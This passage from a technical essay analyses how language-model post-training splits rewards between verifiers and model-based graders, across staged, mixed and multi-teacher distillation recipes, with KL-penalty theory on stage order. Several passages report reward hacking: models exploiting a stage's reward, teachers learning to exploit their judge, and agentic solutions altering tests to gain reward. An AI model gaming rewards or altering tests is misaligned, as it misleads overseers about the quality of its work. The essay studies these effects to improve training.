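In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek replaced R1's sequence with a single stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. Before that stage, it trained separate specialists and distilled them into one model, so only the last part of the process is single-stage. The paper describes a large pipeline for creating agent tasks and reports about 85,000 agent prompts, including 24,000 coding tasks and 50,000 search questions. These figures exclude the reasoning and preference prompts in the mixed stage, so they are not enough to calculate the model-graded share.

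Rastogi and colleagues cite Nemotron 3 Nano as an example of unified training across many domains. NVIDIA did train it on all its environments (sets of tasks, each with a way to score them) at once, but it followed this mixed stage with a separate stage using the generative reward model, then another mixed stage. NVIDIA describes the mixed stages as having "verifiable rewards", although judges scored two of the environments.

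*Nemotron 3 Nano* gives unusually detailed task counts. Judges scored 12,000 questions on long documents and 3,000 tasks with subtle instructions, which together make up 4.3% of the total of about 350,000 tasks. Their share of the rollouts could be quite different, because NVIDIA removed tasks that the model always solved and kept a fixed ratio of domains in each batch, which it didn't publish. If each of the nine environments had supplied an equal part of every batch, judges would have scored 22% of the rollouts.

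The reward-model stage adds to both figures. NVIDIA used 128 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in every stage, so Nano's steps are comparable across stages, but its description does not give the number of steps. If the reward-model stage made up 10% of the steps, the total model-graded share would be 14% if tasks are sampled in proportion to their numbers, or 30% if environments are weighted equally.

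NVIDIA's later reports use the same label for wider mixtures. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 environments in its stage with verifiable rewards, including safety and chat, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has a similar list, so the label alone does not identify the grader of a chat reply. In Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA explicitly combined verifiable rewards and human-preference training in one stage and sent each sample to the appropriate verifier or reward model. It published the number of steps and the batch size for that stage but not the fraction of samples sent to each grader. Such proportions are practical to report, since NVIDIA published the share of prompts assigned to each teacher in a later distillation stage.

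| Model | Arrangement | Published counts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Reasoning stage, then general stage | 3,995 prompts and 170 steps for reasoning | Rollouts per step; all counts for the general stage |
| Solar Open | Reasoning phase, then preference and safety phase | About 200,000 prompts, usually with 8 to 16 responses each, for reasoning | Grader split; size of the second phase |
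| A.X K2 | Mixed goals in every stage | About 100,000 prompts in all; 80 per batch; 16 rollouts each | Split by group and by stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One mixed stage after distilling specialists | About 85,000 agent prompts | Reasoning and preference prompts; grader split |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Mixed stage, reward-model stage, mixed stage | Tasks per environment; 2,048 rollouts per step | Number of steps; ratio of domains |
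| Nemotron 3.5 Super | One joint stage, then distillation from teachers | 120 steps; 8,192 rollouts per step | Grader split of the joint stage |

The developers also disagree about the reasons for mixing or separating rewards. DeepSeek limited R1's exposure to reward models by adding them late, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* argues that this was feasible only once the model had a solid foundation in reasoning. NVIDIA, by contrast, reports in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) that simultaneous training was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than its earlier staged approach. SK Telecom likewise found that training one capability at a time often led the model to exploit that capability's reward and get worse at other things.

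These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the mixed stages began from models that already had extensive supervised training in reasoning. NVIDIA's main illustration is that Nano's benchmark scores rose steadily during mixed training. This shows that mixing worked, but it doesn't separate the effect of mixing from the effects of the data or the amount of training.

### Comparing a staged recipe with a mixed one

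Weighting each stage by its number of rollouts gives the same share wherever the stage boundaries fall, so it works for both staged and mixed recipes. But this share doesn't show whether model-graded training came early or late, so a second figure should describe the timing. That figure could be the average position of the model-graded rollouts, from 0 at the start of reinforcement learning to 1 at the end. For example, a staged recipe might have 1 million rollouts scored by verifiers, then 500,000 rollouts with reward models scoring 60% of them, while a mixed recipe might have 1.5 million rollouts with reward models scoring 20% throughout. The model-graded share is 20% in both, but the average position is later in the staged recipe.

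| Measure | Staged recipe | Mixed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Model-graded share of all rollouts | 20% | 20% |
| Average position of model-graded rollouts | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Model-graded share of the last third | 60% | 20% |
| Model-graded share with equal weight for each stage | 30% | 20% |

The two recipes used reward models equally often, and every difference in the table comes from timing. Weighting the stages equally would make the staged recipe appear to have used them more often.

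A grader's timing is sometimes easier to establish than its share. In R1's second stage, the average position was about 0.88 if the mix of prompts stayed constant over the last 400 steps. In Nemotron 3.5 Super's joint stage, it would be 0.5 for any constant mixture, even though the share is unknown. But the mixture can change during a stage, so developers would need to record the cumulative number of rollouts each grader scores as training proceeds. Upstage could readily do this for Solar Open, because its system computes rewards separately for each domain and saves them all to disk before each round of training.

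## Graders that act through generated data and teacher models

Adding up reinforcement learning steps works best when each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. Many pipelines don't do this. A developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and keep only the text that the later model generated, or train several models separately and have one student imitate them. The graders in those other runs still influence the final model, even though the steps they scored are not part of its own training. A simple count of steps can therefore miss some graders and count others twice.

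### R1's restart from the base model

The supplementary material of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both supervised stages started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model, and that each made two to three passes through its data. Some secondary accounts say instead that the second supervised stage continued from the checkpoint produced by the first reinforcement learning stage, probably because that checkpoint generated most of the second stage's data. DeepSeek kept the generated text but discarded the checkpoint's weight changes.

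| Training run | Starting weights | Graders | How the run reached R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Verifiers | Cold-start examples, then the text that the next model generated |
| First supervised stage | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Rules that filtered R1-Zero's outputs | Text generated after the next stage |
| First reinforcement learning stage | First supervised model | Verifiers | About 600,000 accepted examples |
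| Second supervised stage | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Rules and a judge that filtered outputs | Weights |
| Second reinforcement learning stage | Second supervised model | Verifiers and reward models | Weights |

R1-Zero's verifiers influenced R1 by the longest route, through two successive sets of generated text. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept the readable ones with correct final answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and annotators checked the results. These cold-start examples trained the model that went through the first reinforcement learning stage, and that model then generated the data for the second supervised stage. The editing affected the style. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes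 "I".

The model-graded share of R1's rollouts depends on which of these runs are counted. It is about 11% for the second reinforcement learning stage alone, about 4% with the first stage added at the rough estimate of 2,500 steps, and about 1% with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps added too. The 4% figure is the least consistent because it includes one run that influenced R1 only through generated text but excludes another run that did the same.

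All three figures also omit DeepSeek-V3's role as a grader. DeepSeek added reasoning problems for the second supervised stage, and for some of these, DeepSeek-V3 compared each response with a reference answer. Its judgments determined which of those responses R1 was trained to imitate, but they were never used as rewards in R1's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek does not report how many responses DeepSeek-V3 accepted. If they made up 16% of the 600,000, there would be 96,000 of them, slightly more than the estimated 93,000 rollouts that reward models scored in the second reinforcement learning stage.

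The supervised stage is hard to treat as a small adjustment between the two reinforcement learning stages. It had 804,745 examples, so two to three passes amount to between 1.6 and 2.4 million presentations, compared with about 870,000 rollouts in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. Its learning rate fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the first reinforcement learning stage used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and the second kept most of the first's settings. These numbers do not measure relative influence, because the two kinds of training produce different updates.

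Mathematics, code, science and logic account for 78% of the supervised examples and, because their responses are longer, 94% of the tokens. A model trained with verifiers generated most of this text, which then had to pass a verifier or a judge. The other roughly 200,000 examples, on subjects such as writing and translation, came partly from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. A count of R1's rollouts would not include the influences these examples carry over from V3's development.

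### Graders as rewards and as filters

A reward affects what the model learns from every rollout, including the failures. Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and 12 answers are correct. Under GRPO, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so the update also makes the wrong answers less probable. If the developer uses the same verifier as a filter, they keep some or all of the 12 correct answers and train a model to reproduce them token by token, and the four wrong answers have no effect on that training. If the grader returns a score, filtering also discards how much better one accepted answer was than another.

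A filter passes on the full text of what it accepts, including features it didn't check. For example, a program that compares final answers can admit a solution to the training data along with its layout, vocabulary and reasoning habits. Those features come from whatever trained the model that generated the solution. For R1, that included the language-consistency reward from the first reinforcement learning stage, which could affect the final model only through the generated text.

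The effect of the selection itself can be calculated. If a model solves a problem with probability p, keeping only its correct answers makes each of them 1/p times as probable as before. The accepted answers then differ from the model's usual output by:

log₂(1/p) bits

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 3.3 bits at a pass rate of 10%, 1 bit at 50% and 0.07 bits at 95%. A filter that accepts nearly everything therefore changes the data very little, even if it checks every example. Such a filter resembles a verifier in GRPO that gives every rollout in a group the same reward.

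The calculation also suggests why a judge may be safer as a filter than as a reward. One round of filtering can only select flawed outputs that the generator already produces. Reinforcement learning can make such outputs more common at each step and then sample from the changed model, so the shift can accumulate. Filtering repeatedly with a newly trained generator each time would remove much of this difference.

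The same grader can both select data for supervised training and supply rewards for reinforcement learning. To train Solar Open 2 on office work, Upstage used a rule or a judge to check each criterion in a task's rubric. The results determined which examples entered supervised training and also supplied the reinforcement learning rewards (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Upstage, 2026). A developer could report two numbers for such a grader: the rollouts it scored for reinforcement learning and the examples it accepted for supervised training. Adding them would be misleading, because the rewards compare attempts and can push the model toward or away from each one, while an accepted example only trains the model to copy it.

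Graders can also learn from other graders. DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness reward model on pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared four times, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. Every reward from that model therefore reflects some of DeepSeek-V3's preferences. It is probably best to assign each rollout to the grader that scored it and note where that grader got its labels, because tracing them further would soon involve the whole history of the company's models.

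### Qwen3 and the smaller models

The third stage for Qwen3's largest models, a second round of supervised fine-tuning, continued from the checkpoint that reinforcement learning on reasoning had produced, rather than restarting. The 235-billion-parameter model therefore still had the weight changes from its 170 steps of this reinforcement learning when the general stage began, although later updates may have altered their effects. This makes adding steps across Qwen3's two reinforcement learning stages easier to justify than doing the same for R1.

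The Qwen Team also used the reasoning checkpoint to generate the third stage's examples with long chains of thought, so the verifiers influenced the later model through both its weights and its training data. Counting the 170 steps and then the accepted examples as further verifier-graded training would count much of the same influence twice, because the examples partly served to preserve what the model had learned in those steps.

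The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training the smaller Qwen3 models on larger ones through both on-policy distillation and off-policy distillation, in which the student trains on text that the teacher generated. It reports that distillation clearly outperformed reinforcement learning for these models, in both results and efficiency. The amount of training a student receives is therefore a poor guide to how much it inherits from its teacher. Distillation also has no grader of its own, so calculating the student's grader share directly would mean dividing zero by zero. The teacher's grader share is a sensible substitute.

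That substitute works only with the right teacher. DeepSeek also released six smaller "R1-Distill" models, which it made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. It generated those examples before R1's second reinforcement learning stage, so they carried no influence from the helpfulness and safety reward models that scored part of that stage. Assigning R1's 11% to the smaller models would therefore be a mistake. One of the six started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, so Meta's graders also influenced its weights.

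### Training one student from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation extends this method to several specialists. Developers of models including DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3, Solar Open 2 and Beam have adopted it. The process has four steps.

1. The developer trains several specialists separately, usually from a shared checkpoint. One may train on mathematics and another on conversation.
2. The student, which will become the final model, generates a response to each prompt.
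3. A routing rule assigns the prompt or the response to one of the specialists, which acts as the teacher.
4. The teacher calculates how probable it finds the student's tokens, or every possible token at each position, and an update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The usual loss at a given position is the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's:

D = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)], summed over the vocabulary

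Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give token v. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is about 0.31, and it falls to zero if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities. Every position has its own loss, whether or not the final answer is correct, so the student gets much more detailed guidance than it would from one reward per response.

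The implementations differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. Beam and Solar Open 2 calculate the loss over the whole vocabulary. To keep the data transfer manageable, their teachers send internal activations, from which the training system reconstructs the probabilities. DeepSeek-V4 also uses this technique, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a simpler version that uses only the probability of the token the student sampled. The logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's replaces the advantage, so the update raises the token's probability if the teacher's is higher and lowers it if the teacher's is lower.

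In this version the teacher is formally close to a grader, because it assigns each token a number that acts like a reward. But listing it as a model-based grader would hide what a grader share is meant to show, because a teacher trained entirely on unit tests would look the same as one trained entirely on a judge's opinions. Tracing the teacher's preferences back to the graders that trained it is more informative.

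### The graders behind the teachers

Motif Technologies trained seven teachers, six with reinforcement learning and one with supervised fine-tuning.

| Motif 3 teacher | Graders |
|---|---|
| Agentic tool use | Verifiers that check the outcome |
| Professional work | A judge that compares documents with a reference |
| Software engineering | Tests that select supervised examples |
| Long-context reasoning and abstention | A judge with four grades |
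| Mathematics | Verifiers where possible, a judge otherwise |
| Code and science | Tests and scientific software where possible, a judge otherwise |
| Chat | For Korean tasks, a judge with a rubric, followed by a length rule |

The company describes the reinforcement learning tasks as spanning 13 "verifier domains", although judges scored several of them. During distillation, it switched off grading by the environments, so no verifier or judge scored the student's outputs. Each prompt went to the teacher for its domain. The description of this stage does not give each teacher's share of the prompts. If the seven teachers had supervised equal shares of the rollouts, and if judges had scored all of the chat teacher's tasks, between 43% and 71% of the student's supervision would trace back to model grading. The range comes from the unknown mix of graders for two of the teachers, one for mathematics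 and one for code and science.

Upstage trained twelve specialists for Solar Open 2 in three groups: reasoning; agent tasks and tools; and instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention. The model's distillation stage also had no external reward. Upstage argues that reinforcement learning had already built the rewards into the specialists' probabilities, so adding them again would be largely redundant. It accepted that without an external reward, the student would have less chance of surpassing its teachers.

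That argument supports tracing a student's graders through its teachers, but it applies to bad rewards as well as good ones. Upstage points out that a student trained without a reward can't exploit one, but a teacher may already have learned to exploit its judge, and the student would learn the same behavior by imitation. Upstage also says that each specialist learned from verifiable rewards, yet a judge assesses some of the criteria in the rubrics for its office tasks.

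Reflection, the company that developed Beam, used only two teachers, an agentic expert and an alignment expert. The agentic expert trained on mathematics, science, programming, web search and similar tasks. The alignment expert trained on safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness, with a mixture of programmatic checks, judges applying rubrics, and reward models that write out their assessments. For example, a database engine could check the answers to some of its long-document questions, and some instruction-following responses had to satisfy both a program and a judge.

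The agentic expert was also graded by both verifiers and a judge. When a solution to a software or terminal task passed its tests, the judge looked for signs of cheating and could reduce the correctness score to zero. If 40% of rollouts passed their tests and the judge rejected 5% of those, it would have examined 40% of the rollouts but changed the reward in only 2%. It is reasonable to count these rollouts under the verifier, following the convention of crediting the grader that assesses substance. A note should still mention the judge, because without the judge the model could have received full reward for altering the tests.

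### Calculating the inherited share

Let r(k) be the fraction of the student's distillation that teacher k supervised, and let s(k,g) be the share of that teacher's own training that came from grader type g. The student's inherited share is:

S(g) = Σ r(k) × s(k,g), summed over all teachers k, with Σ r(k) = 1

Suppose that 70% of rollouts go to a teacher with 5% model-based grading and 30% go to a teacher with 80%. The inherited model-graded share is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 27.5%. If one of the teachers had also learned by distillation, we would first calculate its inherited share, then use that in the formula.

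Beam's report gives routing probabilities for each type of task:

| Type of task | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science; code and terminal tasks; search; tool use from reasoning-only datasets | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use from mixed datasets | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following; questions about supplied documents; long-context tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation; knowing when to abstain; model identity; safety | 0% | 100% |

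These figures do not give each expert's overall share, because Reflection's description of the stage does not include the number of tasks of each type. If the four rows had supplied 55%, 10%, 18% and 17% of the rollouts, the alignment expert would have supervised 30%, as in the invented case. If Reflection published the size of each group, readers could calculate r(k) and would then need only the two experts' own grader shares.

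### What the formula leaves out

The formula has the same problem with units as an ordinary grader share. Beam's loss averages over all tokens in a batch, so a teacher that supervises longer responses gets more weight. If the responses supervised by the first teacher in the invented case were five times as long as the others, they would contain 92% of the tokens, and the inherited model-graded share would fall from 27.5% to about 11%. Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a student from six specialist models at the video company Kuaishou, and average response lengths ranged from 1,100 tokens for visual perception to 5,500 for general reasoning. They averaged the loss within each teacher's group and then across teachers, so that neither response length nor the amount of data determined a teacher's weight. In the invented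 case, that method would give each teacher half the weight and produce an inherited share of 42.5%.

How to count the inherited share also depends on the student's starting checkpoint. Suppose twelve specialists start from a checkpoint that has already had 1,000 verifier-graded steps, and each trains for 200 more. Judges score all the additional steps for four specialists, and verifiers score the rest. Over the full training history, model-graded steps make up 16.7% of the total for each of those four, so the inherited share is 5.6% with equal routing across all twelve. But if the student starts from the same checkpoint, it already has whatever the first 1,000 steps taught, and the distillation loss is initially zero wherever a specialist's probabilities have not changed since then. To measure the influence of distillation itself, it makes more sense to count only the steps after the split,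 which gives 33%, and to include the earlier steps in the student's own record. Motif 3 fits this case, since its student and all seven teachers came from the same supervised checkpoint.

Equal routing also doesn't mean equal influence when two teachers disagree. For a task that goes to either of two teachers with probabilities r and 1 − r, the distribution that minimizes the average loss at a given position is:

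p(v) ∝ q₁(v)^r × q₂(v)^(1−r)

Suppose a response can start as either a refusal or an answer, and two teachers give the refusal probabilities of 99% and 50%. With equal routing, the ideal student would start a refusal about 91% of the time, rather than the 74.5% given by a simple average. The more confident teacher has more influence than its routing share suggests. A grader that makes a specialist very confident could therefore matter more than one that leaves it near 50%, even if both scored the same number of rollouts.

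Students don't always learn equally well from all their teachers, and routing shares can't be used to predict these differences. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a plain version of the method recovered only 30% of the specialists' average improvement over the starting model. The student slightly exceeded its specialist on business understanding, but its score on agentic business tasks fell from 72.9 to 69.3, while the specialist had reached 74.6. The score fell even though these tasks probably had a large weight in the loss, since their responses were among the longest.

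The full method recovered 97% of the average improvement. It used different training prompts, balanced the teachers' weights, added a frozen copy of the initial student as another teacher, and ended with a short stage to improve lagging skills. It also started by averaging the weights of the original student and all six specialists, which by itself recovered 24%. The specialists therefore influenced the student through their weights before any routing took place. Beam's two experts also influenced their student in an additional way, because the student first trained on text they had generated. Reflection found that this supervised training was important but did not recover both experts' performance without on-policy distillation.

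Finally, the inherited share is an average over all prompts, and a student may behave like different teachers on different prompts. Reflection tested for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversations. Reasoning performance held up, but the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed behavior associated with the alignment expert. Judges could therefore have had a large influence on a model's behavior in conversation and almost none in programming, even if its average model-graded share is 27.5%. For a safety argument about agents, the share for agent tasks would be more relevant than the average.

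### Specialists trained in parallel

In R1, the last graders used were verifiers and reward models, which shared the final 400 steps. Asking which graders came last is not useful for a model distilled from specialists trained in parallel. The specialists may finish training at different times, but none builds on another's weights and distillation can use all of them from its first step, so reversing the order in which they finished would not change the student.

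A rule that counts only the last stage also fails, because that stage is distillation and no grader scores the student's outputs. Counting the stage before it doesn't help, because all the specialists are equally close to the final model. In Motif 3, a test suite, a mathematics checker and a judge of Korean prose would all be the "last grader". The average position of model-graded rollouts describes timing in a single sequence, so it can still be calculated within each specialist's training but not across specialists.

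The idea that later graders override earlier ones also has to be modified here. When specialists disagree, the outcome depends on routing, response length and confidence, not directly on the order in which the specialists were trained. An earlier checkpoint can also serve as a teacher, as when developers use distillation to recover capabilities that later training damaged. The graders behind that checkpoint would then influence the model early in its history and again near the end.

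## When a later stage overrides an earlier one in theory

When several stages train the same weights in sequence, the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty offers only limited support for counting late graders more heavily. In the theory's simplest form, the order of two stages doesn't affect the result, but the choice of which earlier copy of the model to use as the reference policy does.

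### The ideal policy after one stage and after two

Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer x, and let r1(x) be the reward for that answer in stage one. Training looks for the policy p with the highest value of:

(average of r1 under p) − b1 × KL(p, p0)

KL(p, p0) is the KL divergence of p from p0, or how far the model has drifted from its reference policy. The number b1 is the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is:

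p1(x) = p0(x) × exp(r1(x) / b1) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward as b1 × ln[p1(x) / p0(x)] + b1 × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p0 and leaves:

b1 × ln Z − b1 × KL(p, p1)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is zero when p equals p1 and negative otherwise, so p1 is the unique best policy.

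Korbak and his coauthors read this as Bayesian inference. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. Someone who updates on two independent pieces of evidence reaches the same conclusion in either order, provided that the first posterior becomes the second prior. Likewise, if stage two has reward r2 and penalty strength b2, and uses p1 as its reference policy, the ideal result is:

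p2(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(r1(x) / b1 + r2(x) / b2)

The two rewards are added, so swapping the stages does not change the result. If stage two instead keeps p0 as its reference policy, the ideal result is p0(x) × exp(r2(x) / b2), which does not depend on r1. Stage two still starts from p1, but the starting point does not affect which policy is best.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at first. The first reward, r1, gives 1 to A and 0 to B, with b1 = 0.5. The second, r2, gives 1 to B and 0 to A, with b2 = 1. Training on r1 multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, and training on r2 then divides them by exp(1/1), or about 2.7. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favor of A.

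| Reference policy in the second stage | A after r1, then r2 | A after r2, then r1 |
|---|---|---|
| Updated to the first stage's result | 73% | 73% |
| Still the original model | 27% | 88% |

If the reference policy is updated between stages, A wins in both orders because r1 had the weaker penalty. If every stage uses the original reference policy, only the last grader affects the result.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove the same result for a model trained first to be helpful and then to be safe in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, and point out that the order can be reversed. They also tested both orders on Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, using direct preference optimization for each stage. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The two orders produced broadly comparable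 models, with some gaps, most noticeably when helpfulness came second with a penalty strength of 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the gaps may have arisen because the model could not represent the ideal policy or because the optimization did not reach it.

The test matched the theorem only loosely. The first stage used a penalty strength of 0.1 when it trained helpfulness and 0.01 when it trained safety, so at most one pair of runs could have swapped the order while keeping the strength for each objective the same. The setting with the most noticeable gap had no exact counterpart in the other order.

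### Replacing the reference policy repeatedly

Some developers replace the reference policy during a stage as well as between stages. Call the training between two replacements a window. Each window starts from a policy that has already absorbed some of r2, then adds another r2/b2. After k windows of stage two, the ideal policy is:

p(x) ∝ p0(x) × exp(r1(x) / b1 + k × r2(x) / b2)

In the two-answer example, this makes the length of stage two important.

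| Windows of stage two | A, with stage one | A, if stage one had never happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

After five windows, stage one still multiplies the odds of A by 7.4, as it did at the start. Its retention, measured by its effect on the log odds, is 100% in every row. But the later reward now outweighs the earlier one, so the model almost always answers B, and anyone testing it would say that stage two had overridden stage one.

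In this model, a stage's influence is its number of windows divided by its penalty strength, times the difference between the rewards. If the windows are equally long and the penalty and reward scale stay the same, influence is proportional to the number of steps, wherever they come in training. That favors counting all steps equally over giving later steps more weight.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent result that k windows with penalty strength b have the same ideal policy as one long run with strength b/k. The paper tests this by training a small model to summarize Reddit posts. One reward model supplied the rewards, and a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. One run had a penalty strength of 0.3 and a new reference policy every 200 steps,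 while another had a strength of 0.06 and kept its original reference policy. In theory, the two runs should earn about the same reward by around step 1,200, and they roughly did.

However, the gold model gave much higher scores to the run with replacements. No run with a fixed penalty scored as well, whatever the penalty's strength, and neither did a run whose penalty weakened on a schedule chosen to give the same ideal policy in each window. The theory therefore predicted how much reward the model would earn but not how good its summaries would be. Ackermann and colleagues think the replacements steered training toward regions where small changes to the model matter less and the reward model is more accurate.

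If the reference policy never changes, extra training should eventually stop having an effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the success rate of GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards settles at a fixed value above that of the reference policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent checkpoint and restarted the optimizer.

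### GRPO with R1's settings

GRPO does not quite maximize the objective above. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, identify two differences. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and its penalty pulls on the model as if it averaged the drift over the reference policy's answers instead of the trained model's. For two answers and very large groups, they find that the preferred answer's final probability p satisfies:

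b × (p − p_ref) = √(p × (1 − p))

Here p_ref is the reference policy's probability for that answer. Rewards no longer simply add up, so order matters even when the reference policy is updated. In the two-answer example, A ends at 45% if r2 comes last and 85% if r1 does, instead of 73% in both cases. One reason is that rewards are divided by their standard deviation. Once stage one has made B rare, the rewards in stage two vary less, so this division strengthens the push toward B. Vojnovic and Yun show that changing both features would restore the standard kind of formula, in which order has no effect.

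Suppose one stage rewards answer A and the next rewards answer B, with the same settings for both. If each stage lasts one 400-step window, with R1's weak penalty of 0.001 and a new reference policy every 400 steps, the two theories predict different results. Under the standard formula, each stage multiplies the odds of its preferred answer by e^1000, so the two effects cancel and each answer ends up with a probability of 50%. Under the GRPO formula, the later stage overrides the earlier one, and B ends up with a probability of more than 99.999%.

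R1's training could hardly have reached either result. After an ideal first stage under the GRPO formula, the probability of B would be about 1 in 4 million. A window of 400 steps has 204,800 rollouts, so even if every prompt offered this choice, B would probably never come up, and the second grader would have no instance of B to reward. The ideal policy is therefore a poor guide to a stage with such a weak penalty, and the number and size of the updates almost certainly limited R1's learning more than the penalty did.

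The replacement schedule raises the same problem. If the second stage in *DeepSeek-R1* kept the first stage's schedule, counted from its own first step, a replacement at step 1,600 would have split the 400 steps with reward models into 300 and 100. In the ideal theory, every window runs until the model stops changing, so these would count as two full windows with equal influence.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

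Real stages usually end before they converge. If stage two keeps the original reference policy but stops early, some of r1's effect remains because training started from p1. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms and found that the most important part of the weight change grew linearly throughout training, and that early checkpoints were enough to predict later ones. A model's weights would have changed more slowly as it got close to its ideal policy, so these runs probably stopped well short of it.

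Stopping early can also protect the first stage. Under a basic policy gradient, the log-odds of two answers change at a rate proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. If an early stage makes an answer rare, any later stage will therefore be slower to bring it back. GRPO partly corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation, but only in groups where the rare answer appears. At a probability of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 would not contain it. "Rich-get-richer dynamics", which can give the earlier stage an advantage, are among the main ideas in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a blog post on how the starting policy affects later reinforcement learning.

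Many developers use no penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Korbak and his coauthors explain that without a penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. An earlier reward can then affect only the choice among those answers when several tie.

Such ties are common with verifiers, however. Suppose stage one rewarded clear explanations and stage two only checks the final number. Every correct solution, clear or not, gets the same reward in stage two, so the verifier doesn't directly push the model away from clear explanations. Clarity could still suffer if unclear solutions were more often correct. A later grader with coarse scores may therefore override less of the earlier training than one that gives every answer a different score.

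A tiny penalty can also do more than the formula for the ideal policy suggests. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training could easily collapse without a penalty and that a strength of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. R1's penalty of 0.001 might have helped keep training stable even if it did little to preserve earlier behavior.

The theory also assumes an unrestricted policy, meaning that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A neural network can't do this because the same parameters produce all its answers. This limitation matters most when two stages use different prompts.

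### Stages with separate prompts

The two-answer example assumes that both graders score answers to the same prompt. If stage one uses only mathematics problems and stage two uses only requests for letters, stage two's objective does not include mathematics. With an unrestricted policy, stage two would therefore leave the answers to mathematics problems exactly as they were, whichever reference policy it used. Any override must come from shared parameters, where an update that improves letters also changes how the network computes answers to mathematics problems.

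Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Nemotron-Cascade*, training NVIDIA models in one domain after another, from human preferences to software engineering, with no penalty and as little overlap between the prompts as possible. They removed mathematics and competitive programming from the human-preference stage, partly because a reward model grades such answers less reliably than a verifier does. They expect forgetting mainly when rewards conflict on similar prompts, as when one stage rewards concise answers and another rewards detailed working. They argue that the rewards in their domains largely overlap, because they all favor outputs that are better, more accurate and closer to what people prefer or verifiers accept.

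Wang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is less prone to forgetting than supervised training because the model generates its own training data. It keeps producing old behaviors, and those that still earn rewards survive. This is a good reason to expect general habits, such as checking one's work, to last. The argument is less convincing for specialized skills, because a model that is only writing letters produces no geometry proofs for a grader to reward. How much models forget in practice has to be measured, but a simple model shows what forgetting through shared parameters would depend on.

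### How an earlier change fades

Near a minimum, a smooth loss is approximately quadratic. Along one direction in parameter space, stage two's loss is then:

L(θ) = ½ × h × (θ − θ*)²

The parameter value θ* is best for stage two, and the curvature h describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. One step of gradient descent with learning rate a multiplies the distance from θ* by (1 − a × h). Now compare two models that go through the same stage two, one of which had moved by an amount d during stage one. After n steps, the remaining difference between them is:

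d × (1 − a × h)^n

Retention in this model is therefore (1 − a × h)^n, so small differences in a × h have large effects over hundreds of steps.

| Learning rate × curvature | Left after 400 steps | Left after 1,700 steps | Steps until half is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | almost none | 69 |
| 0.001 | 67% | 18% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 96% | 84% | 6,931 |

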